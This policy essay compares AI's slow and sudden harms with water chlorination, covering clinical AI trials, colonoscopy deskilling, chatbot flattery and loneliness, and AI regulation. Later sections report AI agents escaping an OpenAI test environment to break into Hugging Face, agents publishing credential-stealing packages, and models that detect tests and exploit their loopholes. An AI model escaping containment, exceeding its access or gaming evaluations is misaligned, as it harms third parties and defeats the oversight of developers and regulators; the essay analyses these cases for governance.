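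At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025.

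Doctors judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other officers' patients. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38 percent of patients answered the follow-up call.

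OpenAI paid for the study and helped to write it. A bigger concern is that the doctors judged written records, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method at two Nigerian clinics, where doctors examined the same patients themselves and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

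*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patients' health more carefully, in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. They also judged about 4 percent of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

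The tool may well help some patients greatly. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without it. But such cases are too rare to show up among a few thousand patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

Korom and colleagues found some sign that officers were learning from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those who could not. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may merely have learned to write entries that avoided a red response. To find out which, Penda would have to take the tool away and test how well the officers worked without it.

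### Finding growths in the bowel

In AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

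In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The gain in ordinary practice seems to be smaller. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that the rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities given AI devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 others. A trial at expert centres found no significant gain in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited risk of bowel cancer (GI & Hepatology News, *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*).

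Detecting more growths does not necessarily mean fewer cancers. Many of the extra growths are tiny, and the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39 percent increase in removals of one harmless kind. Evidence from American health records is more encouraging. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that cancers between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. Other changes in care over the same years could explain part of that drop.

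### The Polish study

Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off by date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done on days without AI in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

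The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI pay less attention without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was running.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same time, such as Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers had no record of how long doctors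 spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate on days with AI, 25.3 percent, was also below the earlier 28.4 percent, although that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. If the drop was real, either the patients had changed or the doctors had become less attentive even when using AI. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so any growths they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

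### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
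| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their performance afterwards was no better or worse than at the start.

This weakens the case for a lasting loss but does not refute the Polish result. The interval for the experienced doctors is still consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial would also have missed a decline confined to smaller polyps. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

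*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, but they may have improved with experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

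The Polish result seems more likely to reflect a temporary lapse in attention than a lasting loss of skill, and the change in patients could account for much of it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare the two groups on days when neither had it.

### When would the loss cancel the gain?

Suppose doctors who are used to AI perform colonoscopies on 1,000 patients. Assume their detection rate is 4.2 percentage points above the old rate when AI is running, as at the American veterans' facilities, and 6.0 points below it when AI is off, as in Poland. Assume also that patients examined with and without AI are alike, that the loss is the same however often a doctor works without AI, and that every detection is equally valuable.

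If AI runs for all 1,000 patients, doctors find adenomas in 42 more of them than before. If it is unavailable for 100, they find adenomas in about 38 more of the other 900 and 6 fewer of the 100, for a net gain of 32. The gain disappears when the unaided share reaches:

4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 6.0) = 41 percent

Other plausible figures give very different answers:

| Gain with AI (points) | Loss without it (points) | Basis | Unaided share at which the gain disappears |
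|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 6.0 | Gain in the randomised trials | 57% |
| 2.1 | 6.0 | The same, if unaided doctors in those trials had already lost 6.0 points | 26% |
| 4.2 | 1.6 | Smallest loss in the Polish interval | 72% |
| 4.2 | 10.5 | Largest loss in the Polish interval | 29% |
| 4.2 | 0 | No loss | Only at 100% |

Budzyń and colleagues raise an objection to the randomised trials that bears on the 2.1-point gain. If doctors who alternate between working with and without AI do worse without it, the trials compared AI with an artificially poor standard. The Polish figures alone show no gain, because detection with AI was lower than before AI arrived.

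The American gain is probably an underestimate because it covers every colonoscopy at the facilities with AI, including those in which the doctor did not switch it on. It therefore already reflects part of any decline in how well doctors perform without AI. A hospital whose AI is off for a few days a year should still gain much more than it loses. The risk is greater for doctors who split their time between a hospital with AI and one without, and for a hospital that stops paying for the software.

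### Keeping the skill

The Polish doctors' detection fell even though they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. Regular unaided practice, the obvious remedy, may therefore not be enough on its own if the problem is inattention. Budzyń and colleagues propose research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a case through for themselves, for example by having them commit to a judgement before they see the software's. In colonoscopy, a doctor could inspect each stretch of bowel first and then switch the AI on for a second look, though this would take longer.

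Pedersen and colleagues would give AI mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, since only the inexperienced doctors in their trial benefited. But Dominitz and colleagues found similar gains among doctors with low and high initial detection rates. Trainees may also have the most to lose, because they have not yet learned to work without AI. Dominitz asks in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* whether trainees will learn to look for the AI's green boxes instead of polyps. They could practise without AI on recorded examinations, at no risk to patients.

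### Monitoring by regulators

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their devices. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some devices. In draft guidance of January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance in use, and that September it asked for public comment on how to measure that performance.

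The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect evidence on a device throughout its life and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor how the systems perform and to help users stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. The AI Act's duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

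Incident reports are a poor way to detect lost skill. When a doctor misses an adenoma with the AI switched off, the device has not malfunctioned, and usually nobody knows about the miss. The review *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends that doctors report the software's errors, such as polyps it fails to mark, but those reports would not show whether the doctors' own skills had declined. A regulator would need to compare detection rates from examinations done without AI before and after a hospital adopts it.

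Those rates have to come from many doctors together. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent takes roughly 800 unaided examinations in each period, which could be years of work for one doctor. A large hospital network could easily collect that many. The Veterans Health Administration performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and has decided to buy AI for all its facilities, so it will no longer have hospitals without AI for comparison. If it switched the AI off for a randomly chosen 1 percent of examinations, it would have 2,400 unaided results a year to compare with its earlier records. On the assumptions above, doctors would miss adenomas that they would have found with AI in about 100 patients a year, or about 245 if their unaided skill had declined as much as in Poland.

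## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who expect AI to do slow, widespread harm have usually compared it with asbestos or industrial chemicals. Mathias (2019), in *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*, reports that the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, with asbestos at a medical conference in Boston on June 18, 2019. According to the fuller account in HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*, he said that machine learning was everywhere although nobody had explicitly installed it, and that people might discover its bad effects only when it was too hard to remove. Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* reports a similar remark by the writer Cory Doctorow. The emptywheel blog post *A Fake Tornado Over Fake Sunflowers* comes closer to drinking water, comparing language models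 with lead, which the Romans used for water pipes although they knew it was poisonous.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, develops the idea furthest in Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Forever chemicals are PFAS, long-lasting synthetic compounds that manufacturers put into raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into water supplies and people's blood.

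Bogen focuses mainly on what American regulators learned from such cases. In the 1970s, federal agencies using the same studies produced very different estimates of a chemical's risk because each made its own assumptions about low doses. In 1983 a National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, urged them to separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it. Bogen thinks AI developers mix the two when they choose the tests used to decide whether their own model is fit for release.

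Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match for AI. None of these works compares AI with water chlorination, and a web search found no work that does.

The choice of comparison matters because each one suggests a policy. Bogen points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want arms control, while people who compare it with electricity usually want governments to leave innovators alone. Comparing AI with asbestos suggests removing it, and comparing it with chlorine suggests that everyone should keep using it while experts gradually reduce its side effects, a conclusion AI companies would welcome.

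### The argument from chlorination

Put as a set of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The benefit is large and proven.
2. The harm to each person is small, delayed and bounded.
3. Researchers can measure the harm.
4. Producers can reduce it cheaply without losing the benefit.
5. The people who bear the harm also gain.
6. A regulator can compel producers to change.

If all six conditions are true, it makes sense to keep the technology and work on the harm, as American regulators did after 1974. Chlorination does not meet them perfectly. Nobody has proved that by-products cause cancer in people, and the benefit of chlorine in cities that already filtered their water is uncertain. It is therefore fair to judge AI by whether it meets the conditions much less well than chlorination did.

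### Benefit and harm

Breast screening passes the first test because, in the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it while doing little more than half as much reading. The Kenyan clinics are a weaker case because reviewers rated the diagnoses made with AI as better, but the trial could not show that patients were healthier.

General chatbots have so many uses that nobody has a measure of their benefit comparable to the typhoid death rate. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), cites a study of American adults in August 2024. The study found that 40 percent had used generative AI, but that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. The gain is probably much larger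 now, because AI has improved greatly and many more people use it. But an economic gain doesn't show that a companion app helps a lonely teenager. AI products differ so much that each needs its own evidence, whereas chlorine does the same job in every waterworks.

For most people in the two AI cases, the harm appears to be small. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the Polish doctors' lower detection rate may have been a temporary lapse in attention. But if the families who blame chatbots for suicides are right, the harm to those users was severe and did not take long to appear. The flattery in OpenAI's update also became obvious within days, so some of the harm from chatbots is not latent.

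The biggest difference between AI and chlorinated water is whether the harm has a limit. Even if by-products caused every bladder cancer in the United States, that would be about 85,000 cases a year. The number could not jump from one week to the next, because the chemistry of chlorine does not change, whereas a developer can change a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it. Bogen lists this among the weaknesses of her own analogy between AI and radiation, since the physics of radiation is stable but a minor adjustment can alter how safe a model is.

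The scale of AI deployment makes the problem of delayed harms worse. Chlorination took about ten years to reach a thousand North American towns, and each town ran its own plant and made its own mistakes. OpenAI took about two days to release its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

### Measuring the harm and reducing it

An AI company has better records of exposure than any water utility. It knows who used its product and for how long, and it can give different versions to people chosen at random. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about this many people in each:

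n ≈ 16 ÷ 0.10² = 1,600

That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and the answer could arrive within months, whereas researchers studying bladder cancer had to reconstruct what people drank over forty years. The main obstacle in AI is access to the records. OpenAI owns them and has little reason to publish a result that makes its product look bad. It would also need users' consent to ask about their friendships and moods.

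Testing a product before release is harder in AI than in chemistry. Chloroform gives the same peak on a chromatograph whether it comes from a tap or a test bottle. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It uses "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

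Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

Utilities could reduce THMs cheaply because the organic matter that formed them did nothing to disinfect the water. Some harms of AI can also be reduced without making it less useful. Flattery, for example, does not make an answer more accurate, and OpenAI withdrew the worst of it in about a day, with little loss except to users who had enjoyed it.

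Other harms seem to come from the benefit itself. If people become lonelier because a chatbot answers questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, a more helpful chatbot could make them lonelier still, and there is no impurity to remove. Reading fewer mammograms saves radiologists time but also gives them less practice. A hospital could schedule more reading without AI, but it would give up some of the time saved. The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for the slow harms, which most resemble by-products.

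### Who bears the harm, and who can stop it

Almost everyone who bears chlorine's cancer risk also gets safer water. Chatbot users likewise bear risks and get benefits, and they can stop more easily than most people can stop drinking tap water. The fifth premise fails when one person uses AI on another. Bogen gives the example of software that consistently ranks certain job applicants lower. The employer saves time, while an applicant who never gets an interview has no way of knowing why.

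The producers' incentives also differ. A waterworks earns nothing by adding more chlorine than it needs, but an AI company may earn more when people spend longer with its product, which would give it a reason to resist changes that might reduce dependence.

Water utilities were easy for American regulators to oversee because a waterworks cannot move abroad and an inspector can take a sample from any tap. Encryption was much harder to govern, as Vermeer describes. The United States used export controls to limit the spread of encryption software, but the software and the knowledge behind it spread anyway, and constitutional protection of free speech cast legal doubt on the controls. He warns policymakers against relying on controls over non-physical things such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

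A government can order a company to change a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall an "open-weight" model, which anyone may download, once people have copied it. The sixth condition is therefore reasonable to assume for ChatGPT but very unlikely to hold for a model on somebody's home computer. Of the products discussed here, breast-screening software comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Its benefit has been measured, hospitals already keep the necessary records, and medical regulators have power over its makers.

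### Acting too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of the regulator's difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Since nobody can avoid every mistake, he advised preferring technologies and designs that people can correct later.

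The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* differs slightly from Collingridge's dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do nothing or make matters worse, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about losing the power to change a technology. A government that kept that power would still face the evidence dilemma, because it would not know what to change.

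Chlorination is only a partial case of Collingridge's dilemma. In 1908 Jersey City could have insisted on sewers instead of chlorination, but no chemist could have told it about THMs. By the 1970s nearly all of the public water supply in the United States depended on chlorine. Utilities could not easily give it up, but they could change how they used it, and the larger ones cut their THMs by almost half. The pipes, such as Washington's lead service lines, were the hardest part of the system to change.

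Software is easier to change than a waterworks, but the way people live and work around it probably becomes hard to change. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o on its own computers, but some users had come to think of it as a friend. A health service that trains fewer radiologists for ten years because AI reads most of the mammograms cannot quickly make up the shortage if the software performs worse than expected. Zittrain's comparison with asbestos is most convincing as a warning about dependence that builds up without anyone deciding on it.

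AI also leaves researchers less time. Chemists reported THMs 66 years after Jersey City began chlorinating, and the chlorine they studied was the same chemical Leal had used. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has changed the underlying model many times since. A careful study of one version may appear after everyone has stopped using it. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying effects that are likely to outlast a particular model, such as the loss of contact with colleagues.

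### Release and learn

AI developers often defend releasing their models in steps, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". They argue that people learn what a model does by using it while the stakes are still fairly low, and that the developer corrects the faults these users find.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of the industry, make a stronger case for learning from use. They argue that many failures appear only after release. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. If experts cannot predict such failures, rules that depend on prediction will often restrict the wrong things. Restrictions can also do harm. For example, a model that refuses to look for flaws in software cannot help defenders find them, while attackers can train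 their own models.

They therefore recommend "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage from events nobody can foresee. Examples include securing important computer networks, setting up early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report harmful events. They argue that these steps would help whether AI stays an ordinary technology or becomes far more capable than people. They also expect society to have time to prepare, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences.

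The history of water chlorination supports only part of this. Waiting for proof that chlorine was safe would have delayed its use for decades. But sixty years of use did not reveal the by-products until Rook looked for the cause of a bad taste. People learn from experience only about what somebody measures. OpenAI, for example, measured whether users liked its update, and found only that they liked a model that flattered them.

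The expectation of slow adoption also looks less likely to hold than it did when Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy AI for colonoscopy at all its facilities. Many people ask chatbots for advice about illness or despair without needing an institution's permission.

### Measure earlier

Bogen wants researchers to look for harms that build up slowly, before they become obvious, and she wants institutions outside the industry to pay for the work. Otherwise the companies, which know their products best and have the most money at stake, will choose the methods. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* adds that governments cannot regulate what nobody can measure, and that good practices spread only when they are cheap. EPA's THM limit illustrates the first point, since THMs were easy to measure.

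Measurement's great advantage is that every other policy depends on it. The best objection comes from Bogen's history, in which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought that ever more refined estimates of risk could become a permanent excuse for ignoring visible harms. Measurement also doesn't settle disputes about assumptions. According to Bogen, President Trump cited no new evidence when he ordered the US nuclear regulator in May 2025 to reconsider the no-threshold assumption for radiation. EPA's dispute over the health goal for chloroform was also about whether to assume no threshold.

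Bogen also draws on Peter Sandman, an expert on communicating risk, who says that the public's idea of risk includes "outrage" as well as the hazard that experts calculate. Experts who dismiss the outrage lose people's trust, even when their numbers are right. Complaints about companion chatbots for children, for instance, may come before there are statistics on harm and still be a good reason to collect them. But complaints can't replace statistics, because people can also be outraged by small risks, as they apparently were in Peru.

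### Hold back

The case for holding back an AI model concerns harm that nobody can undo. A company can release a product, watch what happens and correct its mistakes if they are reversible, but if they are not, it may be too late to learn from the first failure. A company that holds a model back this year, by contrast, can still release it next year.

But delay can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A delay is easier to justify if it is short and someone can say how the time will be used.

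### Catastrophe is not a by-product

Some people would reject the comparison with water altogether, because the harm they fear most from AI is not a side effect. A utility can reduce THMs without weakening disinfection, but an AI catastrophe would come from the same abilities that make a system useful. For example, a system that can find and repair weaknesses in software can also exploit them. The damage might also be enormous the first time, without decades of mild exposure in which people could notice the harm.

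This fear became more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, escaped from the test environment where OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity task. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* counts roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of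 billions of dollars in damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compared it with an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would. They also argued that a badly behaved system would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

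The Hugging Face incident weakens that second argument, because the agents got into Hugging Face's servers without anyone trusting them with access. A safeguard that relies on people granting access step by step gives little protection against a system that can get in without permission. The incident does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and it could even count as the kind of early failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

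### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the two main reasons are to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

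Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks can be a real commercial sacrifice, but it is only 6 to 12 percent of the extra time he thinks developers need.

A simple calculation shows what such a delay has to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs the world $3 billion in lost benefits and that the catastrophe would cost $300 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

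3 ÷ 300 = 1 percentage point

Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind because the probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards, but nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe. Their objection is right, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the delay achieves nothing.

The weakness of voluntary restraint is that companies can choose not to exercise it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,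 questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The history of water chlorination supports Karpf's doubts about self-regulation. EPA refused to make its 1979 limit on THMs voluntary partly because only a few utilities had reduced their THMs without one.

Amodei opposes a complete halt because he thinks it would be impractical and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The physicist Max Tegmark would put more of the burden on companies. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that developers should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Jersey City's court also relied on an independent examiner, who was right about the bacteria but could not have detected the by-products. Examination before release is therefore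 most useful against dangers that experts already know how to test for, such as an AI's ability to break into computers.

### Regular data and incident reports

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the closest AI equivalents to the water rules on data. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

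Both laws rely heavily on incident reports, whereas EPA's 1996 rule made utilities take measurements on a schedule, whether or not anything had gone wrong:

| | EPA's 1996 data rule | EU AI Act, most capable models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A monthly schedule for 18 months | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
| What it contains | By-products and the conditions that produce them, plus microbes for surface water | Relevant information about the incident | Date, reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description |
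| Slow harm spread over many people | The data could help to reveal it | Unlikely to appear | Unlikely to appear |

European legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for complete AI systems and later applied it to the models inside them. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI thinks "property" probably means physical objects, in which case the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches.

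OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but not one from May 2026 in which its agents flooded a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It is also uncertain how far the reporting duty covers a model that a company uses only internally.

California's definition is narrower still. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A third category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped and attacked another company would often fall outside all four. A state executive order, N-9-26, calls for officials to recommend a wider definition. The Institute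 for Law & AI suggests that developers report escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of weights even if no one is hurt, as well as near misses.

Under SB 53, large developers also send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risks less thoroughly. EPA avoided this loophole by telling utilities what to measure.

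Wider definitions would improve warnings of a catastrophe but do little about latent harm. A small rise in loneliness among millions of people does not happen on a particular day, and no employee would recognise it as an incident. The THMs in tap water in 1973 would not have triggered a report either. The AI Act's separate monitoring duties for high-risk systems are closer to EPA's approach, but a general chatbot usually falls outside that category.

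### Computing power as a surrogate

SB 53 uses computing power as a surrogate for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model may be. This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but warns that the level of capability a fixed threshold represents can change over time. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same performance, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could be matched in 2028 with about 4 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold.

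The water surrogate, THMs, had a similar weakness when utilities changed disinfectant. One advantage over computing power was that THMs are a product of the reaction, and chemists measured them in the water people drank. Computing power is an input, more like the dose of chlorine. A rule based on the dose alone would have treated a clean lake and a muddy river alike. The Institute for Law & AI would place the reporting duty on the developer, so that it covered all of a company's general-purpose models, including smaller and unreleased ones.

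A surrogate based on behaviour, such as a standard test for flattery, would be closer to THMs. Developers could train their models to do well on the test, much as a utility could blow air through its water to remove THMs but leave the heavier by-products behind.

### Protecting the benefit and tightening in stages

EPA's disinfection benchmark made utilities calculate how a change in treatment would affect protection against microbes. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), call for balancing the technology's benefits against its risks, but the law sets no level of benefit that a developer must preserve. This is understandable, because no single number measures how useful a general model is. A benchmark is practical for narrower products. A hospital that wants to restrict AI in colonoscopy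 can estimate how many adenomas its doctors would miss, and a hospital that wants to introduce it can first record how well its doctors detect adenomas without it.

Staged limits depend on collecting evidence at one stage and using it at the next. According to the Reason Foundation, SB 53's reports are similarly meant to give policymakers the information they need to write better rules later. But the state cannot add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. The Institute for Law & AI recommends giving California's emergency-services office that power, since new legislation may be too slow.

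According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Some of these frameworks stage their safeguards through "if-then" commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. This suits AI better than EPA's fixed dates, because nobody knows when a model will reach a given level. However, the company usually decides for itself whether its model has reached that level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

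EPA meant its 1998 by-product limits to be a first stage, but the figures have not changed since, so promising a second stage does not guarantee stricter limits. A fixed limit for water can stay useful that long because the chemistry stays the same. A threshold for AI would need much more frequent review.
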